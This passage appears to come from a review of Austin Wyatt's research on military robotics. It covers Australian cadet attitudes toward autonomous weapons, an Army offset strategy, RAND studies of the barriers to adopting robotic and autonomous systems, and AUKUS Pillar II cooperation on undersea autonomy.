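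The cadets' answers are also hard to compare with civilian opinion. In a poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 59% of Australians opposed autonomous weapons and 16% supported them. Those respondents said whether they approved of the weapons, while the cadets said whether they would serve with them. A cadet might dislike a weapon and still deploy, particularly since junior officers rarely choose their equipment. The cadet survey casts doubt on the assumption that soldiers welcome these weapons, but it can't show whether soldiers oppose them more or less than civilians do.

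### What the cadets worried about

The survey also asked how important 13 possible risks and 10 possible benefits were to the cadets' views. Over 86% rated the accuracy of targeting and identification as an important risk, and 83% said the same of safety. Loss of human control came next at 75.5%, well ahead of accountability at 59.4%. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that cadets worried more about losing control of a machine than about who would be held accountable for it, perhaps because officers already have to think about accountability.

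Respondents found protecting people by far the most persuasive benefit. Between 83% and 89% rated reducing harm to Australian personnel, allied personnel and civilians as important. Only 26.5% rated lower costs as important, though defence planners often use them to justify autonomous systems. Galliott and Wyatt had expected cost to matter more, and they advised the Australian Defence Force (ADF) not to rely on cost savings when introducing soldiers to robots.

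Under 12% of the cadets thought it important to reduce harm to enemy combatants. Galliott and Wyatt call this a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. The laws of war generally allow soldiers to attack enemy fighters and don't require them to minimise the harm, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The same laws protect anyone who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and machines could not reliably make this sort of distinction. A question about surrendering enemies would have revealed more about the cadets' ethics.

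They were also concerned that cadets gave relatively little weight to psychological harm and to conflicts with military values, despite growing evidence of psychological injury among American drone operators. They mainly recommended bringing autonomous systems into officer training at every level and having companies and smaller units experiment with them in war games. Soldiers could use substitutes or tabletop exercises where suitable machines weren't available.

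Practice would help soldiers learn what a machine can do, but it shouldn't be used to talk them out of well-founded doubts. The cadets put accuracy at the top of their list, and their caution agreed with Wyatt's thesis, which had identified target recognition as the main technical obstacle. Training them to recognize when to distrust a robot would be as useful as making them comfortable with it.

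In a related article on weapon design, Galliott and Wyatt found that ease of use would be less of a barrier for future officers than unreliable or opaque decision making. The features they asked about included ways for an operator to see what a robot plans to do, how confident it is, who authorised its actions and whether it has understood a command. Another article from the research, *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2021), covers responsibility for errors. Respondents ranked a list of candidates from most to least responsible when a robot like the third one makes an error while working within the manufacturer's instructions.

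Galliott also used the cadet data without Wyatt. In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka argue that cadets are open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions". This summary is more favourable than "a significant majority would be unwilling" and fits the first three scenarios better. Galliott and his co-authors also warn against uncritical enthusiasm for technology and against moral deskilling, the risk that soldiers lose practice in ethical judgement when machines make decisions for them.

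All these findings come from young trainees at one academy, few of whom could have seen combat. Galliott and Wyatt accept that this limits how far their results apply. They recommend interviews and a further survey of sergeants and other experienced soldiers, whom junior officers rely on for advice.

### An offset strategy for the Australian Army

In *Toward a Trusted Autonomous Systems Offset Strategy*, a longer paper published by the Australian Army, Wyatt and Galliott (2021) asked whether Australia could build an offset strategy on autonomous systems. An offset strategy is a plan to cancel a rival's military advantage by changing how one's own forces fight. The United States and China were pursuing AI to dominate each other. A middle power like Australia has the more modest aim of deterring a larger opponent from attacking by ensuring it would suffer heavy losses.

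Wyatt and Galliott applied the five variables from Wyatt's thesis to Australia, and the results were mixed.

Australia has a huge, thinly populated north and a small army. Indonesia's army is about ten times larger, and the country's defence spending rose by 122% between 2008 and 2017. Wyatt and Galliott saw little reason to copy American weapons meant for war between great powers. They preferred small machines that could help dispersed units watch the northern approaches and survive there.

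Australia's 2019 budget gave defence AU$35.5 billion, far more than any Southeast Asian state spent. But Australia made about two thirds of its military purchases overseas between 2012 and 2018, and 27 of its 40 largest defence companies were foreign-owned or subsidiaries of foreign firms. This reliance on foreign suppliers gives Australia access to advanced technology but makes its supply fragile. In 2019, for example, the army's new Hawkei vehicle fell behind schedule after a foreign subcontractor went into receivership.

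**Organisational capital.** Constant operations since the 1999 intervention in East Timor, and four major reforms in 11 years, had accustomed the army to change. Its weakness was in how it bought equipment. Army leaders praised autonomy in strategy documents, but Wyatt and Galliott found no public evidence that the army had required any significant autonomous functions in a major programme to replace armoured vehicles. Singapore's equivalent vehicle could reportedly operate autonomously alongside a crewed one.

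Wyatt and Galliott had little data on public opinion. They discounted the poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots because it had only two questions, the second only for respondents who opposed autonomous weapons.

Wyatt and Galliott were uncertain whether the Australian Defence Force (ADF) could develop its own way of using autonomous systems. The ADF's early ideas borrowed heavily from British and American documents. In the early 2000s, it had relabelled an American concept of networked warfare for Australian use, but the concept never had much effect on what the ADF bought.

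They concluded that Australia was unlikely to be first in the world with autonomous weapons but could be a fast follower, a state that adopts an innovation soon after the leader demonstrates it. Even then, they expected limited adoption, mainly of small systems for platoons and companies. An uncrewed vehicle could carry ammunition and evacuate the wounded. An AI assistant, which they nicknamed "Lieutenant Siri", could sort incoming intelligence for a commander and reduce the number of staff in a vulnerable headquarters. They were less impressed by robotic exoskeletons, which would let soldiers carry more but add little to what an infantry section could already do.

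Most of their 11 recommendations concern how the ADF buys and learns. They wanted the ADF to make autonomy a formal procurement criterion and to move from a few expensive crewed platforms towards larger numbers of cheap machines. They also proposed a joint AI unit for all three services, more training to build soldiers' trust, and exercises that would produce data for training AI systems.

Their advice on public opinion is harder to defend. They told the ADF to be as transparent as security allowed, but also to "seize the narrative". As an example of what was possible, they cited how American officials had steered discussion of armed drones away from ethical complications and towards efficiency. Doing the same would give the public less of the information it needs to judge the policy. The approach is also poorly supported by their own cadet survey, in which efficiency was one of the least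 persuasive arguments.

### Can the advantage last?

The low barriers that let Australia adopt autonomous systems quickly also help Indonesia, Singapore and every other state it hopes to stay ahead of. This is the paper's central difficulty, and Wyatt's thesis had already raised it in the case of Singapore. Wyatt and Galliott begin by saying that an offset secures a smaller state's position "over the long term", but they end by calling Australia's "inherently transient".

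They argue that if anyone can buy the machines, the advantage will go to the army that keeps finding better ways to use them, so Australia should invest in things that are harder to copy, especially skilled people and relevant data. For instance, sensor data from exercises in northern Australia would help a supply vehicle cross that terrain, and a foreign army couldn't simply buy the data from a civilian company.

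This is a sensible answer, but it depends on the variables where Wyatt and Galliott found Australia weakest. An army has to change its methods and equipment often to renew a temporary lead, and Australia's army was still replacing armoured carriers that had been in service for more than 50 years. Singapore, by contrast, already spent almost 1% of its defence budget on an organisation meant to challenge military orthodoxy. Some of the recommendations would also help Australia's competitors. Wyatt and Galliott want Australia to invest and train with friendly militaries in the region, but these include the neighbours it would be trying to stay ahead of. Joint work could build trust and shared rules, which Wyatt had wanted for Southeast Asia, but it would also spread the knowledge that gives Australia its edge.

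The evidence supports adoption more strongly than it supports an offset. Australia may need autonomous systems just to keep up, and to protect its soldiers from the cheap drones that others will have. Wyatt and Galliott don't show that Australia could stay ahead long enough to make up for its small army.

### Robots in the firefight

Wyatt and Galliott's discussion of armed vehicles to support small infantry units contrasts most sharply with the cadet survey. They recommend developing supervised versions but also see a "significant advantage" in making them fully autonomous. Someone has to watch a supervised machine, and in a firefight that person would be a rifleman or the unit's leader, who already has enough to do. Wyatt and Galliott describe the human role in decisions to use force as the "ultimate sacred cow" and argue that by insisting on it the ADF gives up the chance of a true offset.

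Elsewhere in the same paper, they judge that giving a ground weapon full control over choosing targets would still pose a high risk to civilians and friendly troops. They call meaningful human control vital until the technology improves. In its own robotics strategy, the army also ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons. They don't call for such a vehicle in any of the paper's 11 formal recommendations, so it is best read as a longer-term possibility that they wanted the army to take seriously.

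The cadets would be among the officers leading units with these vehicles. A fire-support vehicle with a fixed job would be more like the survey's third robot than its fourth, so the third scenario is the fairer comparison. Even in that scenario, 35.4% of Army cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy, and another 16.4% were unsure. In the cadet article, Galliott and Wyatt warn that if a platoon's lieutenant distrusts a machine, the soldiers probably will too, and may leave it behind regardless of doctrine. The Army paper doesn't cite the survey. A vehicle meant to free a leader's attention would instead take up more of it if the leader felt the need to keep checking where it was aiming.

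## Policy research at RAND Australia, since 2022

At RAND Australia, Wyatt has worked in teams that study how armed forces can bring AI and robots into service and how allies can develop them together. He was still publishing there in 2026, according to RAND's publication list as of late July. He has also kept a tie with his former university, UNSW, which listed him on the advisory board of its 2023 Pacific Rim conference (UNSW, 2023). RAND was a partner in the event.

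### Why so few autonomous robots reach armies

Wyatt's thesis predicted that autonomous weapons would spread quickly once a first state demonstrated them. Several years later, the Australian Army sponsored a RAND study of why that still had not happened. *Understanding How to Scale and Accelerate the Adoption of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Wyatt, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports the first phase, which aimed to identify the barriers to adoption.

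"Robotic and autonomous systems", or RAS, is the Australian Army's broad term for uncrewed machines, armed or not. The army sorts them into four levels. A person drives a remotely operated machine, monitors an automatic one and supervises an autonomic one. With an autonomous machine, a person starts the process and the machine can then act independently. The RAND team counted only physical robots at this last level, so its definition excludes remotely piloted drones and software that sorts intelligence reports.

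By that standard, the team found "no documented widescale deployments" of weapons that were unequivocally both robotic and autonomous. Loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving onto a target, are harder to classify, and the team acknowledges that lawyers and scholars disagree about them. Some, such as Israel's Harpy, can choose a target by matching its signature against a database. The paper is inconsistent about the Iranian Shahed-136, first including it among munitions that can select and attack targets independently, then describing it as a remotely operated platform when discussing Ukraine.

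Wyatt and colleagues attribute the delay to militaries underestimating how complicated it is to fit the innovation into their existing organisations. They reject three more common explanations. They argue that money can't be the problem, because the United States invested more in AI-related research in 2018 than Indonesia spent on its entire military. They also rule out a lack of interest, since both China and the United States have put autonomy at the centre of their plans. Finally, they doubt that the technology is to blame, because commercial AI tools keep spreading.

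The point about technology is the weakest of the three, and the team later qualifies it. After reviewing earlier research, the team concludes that the technology is not yet mature enough for a lethal autonomous weapon as reliable, explainable and safe as a responsible military would demand. The evidence better supports the paper's other, more modest claim that investment is necessary but not sufficient.

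### Drones, lasers and bricklaying robots

The team looked for barriers in four earlier attempts by militaries or businesses to adopt a new technology. The first was the Australian Defence Force's experience with drones. In July 2003, the army sent four Aerosonde drones to Solomon Islands, its first operational use of drones apart from a brief special forces deployment. The drones left in March 2004 and nothing replaced them. Perhaps the one battery that operated them couldn't staff a second rotation, or the defence science agency that held the lease considered its experiment finished. The need may also have passed.

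Defence moved much faster in 2005 and 2006, when soldiers on operations urgently needed surveillance. It bought six Skylark drones directly from the manufacturer. It also abandoned a slower procurement plan in favour of the ScanEagle, which the US Marine Corps already used. Both were ready to deploy within about a year.

Armed drones fared worse. The air force leased unarmed Herons for Afghanistan, which met enough of the demand that it never felt forced to buy an armed model. It later sent personnel to train in the United States for a planned purchase of a Reaper variant, and Congress approved the export, but Australia never bought the aircraft. The team suggests that the air force didn't see supporting ground troops with drones as part of its main job, and argued harder for fighter aircraft. Ethical concerns may also have contributed.

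Wyatt and colleagues conclude that urgent demand from deployed soldiers is the most effective driver of rapid acquisition. But Defence was buying finished products, and six Skylarks are too few to count as adoption at scale. Ukraine is a better test of whether urgency can bring fully autonomous weapons into service, because few armies have had a more urgent need. In the paper's introduction, they ask why Russia took old tanks out of storage instead of using its Uran armed ground robots, and they describe the uncrewed machines deployed in the war as remotely operated. An urgent need can't by itself make an unreliable machine ready for use, though it can speed up a purchase.

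The second case was directed-energy weapons, mainly lasers, which the United States had funded for 40 years without deploying any at scale. A laser beam doesn't lose momentum and drop like a shell, so testers need a risk analysis before they fire one into the air or beyond the horizon. The parts are fragile, and maintenance requires a clean room. Military leaders have also heard too many promises about lasers to trust new ones, and some decision-makers won't invest until the technology is nearly perfect. Because directed-energy weapons have no civilian market, few companies enter the field and costs stay high. Autonomous machines have an advantage because farms, warehouses and carmakers also want the underlying technology.

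The two commercial cases show that useful machines can spread slowly even outside the armed forces. Conservationists can watch wildlife with cheap drones, but Australian rules generally limit them to one drone at a time, in daylight and within sight. Conservationists also need software and expertise to interpret the images. Construction firms face high initial costs for robots, many of their workers and managers know little about the machines, and unions worry about jobs. The South Korean government, by contrast, gives tax credits to companies that invest in new equipment, and the country has about 1,000 robots for every 10,000 employees.

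### Barriers inside the military

Testing is one of the hardest barriers specific to autonomous machines. If a robot behaves strangely, the cause could be a faulty sensor, bad data, tampering or an unforeseen effect of its software. Field tests are slow and costly, and they show only a small sample of what the machine will do. They may miss changes in a system that keeps learning after deployment. Soldiers need exercises to learn how best to use an armed robot, but exercising with an unreliable one is dangerous, as the South African gun accident in Wyatt's thesis showed.

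Defence departments are also organised to buy particular pieces of equipment, such as a ship or a larger gun, while autonomy is a class of technology that could go into a weapon, a supply truck or a digital assistant. Responsibility for it passes between offices, and a successful prototype can fail to win funding for production, a problem that procurement specialists call the "valley of death". Australia created the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator partly to deal with this problem and made trusted autonomy one of its first six priorities. The RAND team also suggested a joint capability manager, who would argue for autonomous machines on behalf of all three services.

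Military culture can also be an obstacle, since an air force run by pilots may not want uncrewed aircraft. South Korea set up its Tiger Demonstration Brigade for experiments in 2022, with permanent staff, sustained funding and exemptions from some regulations. Britain turned the Yorkshire Regiment's 2nd Battalion, an infantry unit, into one that tries out new equipment and doctrine. The team recommended that Australia create something similar, perhaps from existing special operations or reserve units.

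That seems a sensible way to learn, and it builds on the 2021 offset paper's call for a joint AI unit. But the examples show that two armies created such units, not that the units got robots into wide service. The paper also says the British Army successfully adopted RAS, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that no state had adopted fully autonomous robots at scale.

The team warns against buying robots without a clear purpose. Some militaries spread their money across many missions as "an expensive acquisition hedging strategy". This can take funds from more useful applications and leave decision-makers disappointed with the technology as a whole.

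The legal and ethical barriers include the lack of agreed rules on human control and the risk of unintended escalation. The team is somewhat encouraged by a 2019 incident in which Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone and the two countries avoided further violence. It argues that they could not have done so if the aircraft had carried a crew. That is plausible, but it rests on a single incident. The incident also fits the worry in Wyatt's thesis that governments will take greater risks with machines than with people.

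Soldiers may reject machines they don't trust. In one study the team cites, troops on the ground trusted drones less than crewed aircraft because they preferred human contact. The team recommends exercises to build familiarity, as in the cadet study, but warns that a bad early test could damage trust and put soldiers in danger. It also accepts that no one can predict exactly how an autonomous system will behave. The army had asked how to speed up adoption, so the study treats ethical objections as barriers alongside cost and procurement, although some of those objections are reasons to delay adoption.

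The team compared Australia, the United States, China, South Korea, Britain, Israel and Singapore using the five variables from Wyatt's thesis. It also assessed at what point each state would be satisfied that it had overcome a given barrier. This addressed a gap in the original theory, which covered a state's ability to adopt a weapon but not how reliable the weapon had to be before the state would adopt it. A government that tolerates more mistakes could field a weapon sooner than a richer, more careful rival. The team had limited time and money, and presented the comparison as a starting point for further research.

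### The position in 2025 and 2026

The finding about wide deployment is hard to overturn because the definition is strict. The ADF has invested in the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft, but envisages it as a supervised system, so even a large fleet would not meet the definition. A neighbouring country worried about Australian drones would care about the size of the fleet, whatever its level of autonomy on the army's scale.

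Australia was still working on the transition at the end of 2025, when Davis (2025) examined how to integrate autonomous systems into its forces in *Aligning for advantage*. As of mid-2026, its main new project with its closest allies was due to deliver equipment from 2027. Public announcements may not cover all the work, since an official reviewing the past year's work in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II Advanced Capabilities webinar transcript* (2026) discussed only the unclassified part.

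### Building military AI with allies

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed in 2021. Pillar I will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI, cyber and undersea systems. Turillazzi (2026) argues that Pillar II's priorities shape how Australia develops its own military AI, because shared projects give the country faster access to advanced technology.

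Wyatt contributed to a 2024 RAND report on how Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States could design and develop military AI together and use it responsibly. *Codiseño y codesarrollo de IA entre Estados Unidos, el Reino Unido*, a page from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), reproduces the report's main findings. One obstacle is that all three countries are still working out how to use military AI. Domestic and international regulations also make it difficult for their armed forces to work together, as do rules on data and intellectual property. For example, if Australia can't share the sensor data used to build a model, its partners will struggle to test or improve it.

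The RAND team made six recommendations to the three governments:

1. Prioritise and streamline their approaches to the ethical and legal use of AI.
2. Set up multinational research and development centres.
3. Include data and AI in multinational exercises.
4. Develop compatible concepts for using military AI in operations.
5. Let people move freely between the three countries and encourage collaboration across sectors.
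6. Reduce the burden of rules on data sharing and intellectual property.

The report also finds that cooperation should draw on each partner's strengths while preserving junior partners' perspectives and the value they get from the final product. This matters to Australia, which could supply data and test ranges for systems designed around American needs. None of the six recommendations directly guarantees junior partners a say in the design, though joint research centres and shared operational concepts could help.

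The partners were already testing jointly developed AI in a multinational exercise in 2024. Commodore Rachel Singleton, head of Britain's Defence AI Centre, told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the aim was to make systems designed by each nation work together. Australia has since set its own rules in the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which call for a risk-based approach that keeps individuals accountable for decisions made with AI and complies with domestic and international law. These rules are national, so the three countries would still have to reconcile their approaches.

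### The undersea project

On 30 May 2026 the three governments announced the first "signature project" under Pillar II, which had faced criticism for slow progress, according to the National Law Review. They will develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles. A payload is whatever the vehicle carries for its mission, such as sensors or weapons. Each partner is already working on its own vehicle, so they are not building a new one together, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Launches First Pillar II Signature Project in Undersea Autonomy*.

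The UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) describes two phases. First, each country will develop payloads for a different type of effect, and all three will be able to use them on their own vehicles. Later, they will develop and produce payloads jointly. Planned uses include surveillance, protecting seabed infrastructure, clearing mines and striking targets. The partners also plan common control systems, shared standards, joint operational concepts and trilateral exercises.

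Much of the plan matches RAND's advice. The exercises and shared concepts correspond closely to two of the six recommendations, and giving each country a different type of payload makes use of its strengths. This isn't evidence that the report influenced the project, since allied navies have their own reasons to want compatible equipment. The plan leaves joint development, the hardest part, until later. In the first phase, the countries can develop payloads separately as long as they agree on how to connect and control them. Joint development will require them to share more data and designs, but the fact sheet contains no commitments on data-sharing rules or intellectual property.

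It contains no rules for human control over the planned strike systems either. This is a particular concern underwater, where poor communication may prevent an operator from intervening in time. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* proposes that a review body within the ADF assess high-risk systems before they enter service. It recommends tests with degraded communications, enemy interference and ambiguous contacts, because human oversight that works in calm conditions may fail under pressure. It also supports regional dialogue on the responsible use of military AI, as Wyatt did in his proposal for Southeast Asian standards.

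### Budgets and requirements

Some of Wyatt's work at RAND is about the administration behind these projects. *AUKUS Collaboration Throughout the Capability Life Cycle* (Dowse, McKernan et al., 2024), on which Wyatt is the fifth of eight authors, examines how AUKUS affects defence planning and budgeting. It argues that the three countries need to align their resource allocation with their shared strategy. A joint project can stall if one government funds its part two years after the others.

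RAND also lists Wyatt on four 2024 volumes from a series comparing defence budgeting systems. Two contain case studies of allied and partner nations, and two are executive summaries. He is also listed on a civilian report from the same year about the risks and opportunities of using AI in electricity systems to improve energy security.

His two reports from 2026 continue the work on cooperation. One is *Strategic Cooperation on AI: Core Functions*, and the other deals with defence requirements, the formal statements of what new equipment must be able to do. Society Speaks' *Optimizing Defense Requirements Cooperation Among the United States and Its Allies* (2026) describes it as analysing how the three AUKUS countries can get the most from cooperating on requirements to make their combined forces more effective. In the undersea project, for example, this cooperation matters early on because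 if each navy specifies a different power supply or connector for its vehicles, an Australian sensor won't work on a British vehicle.
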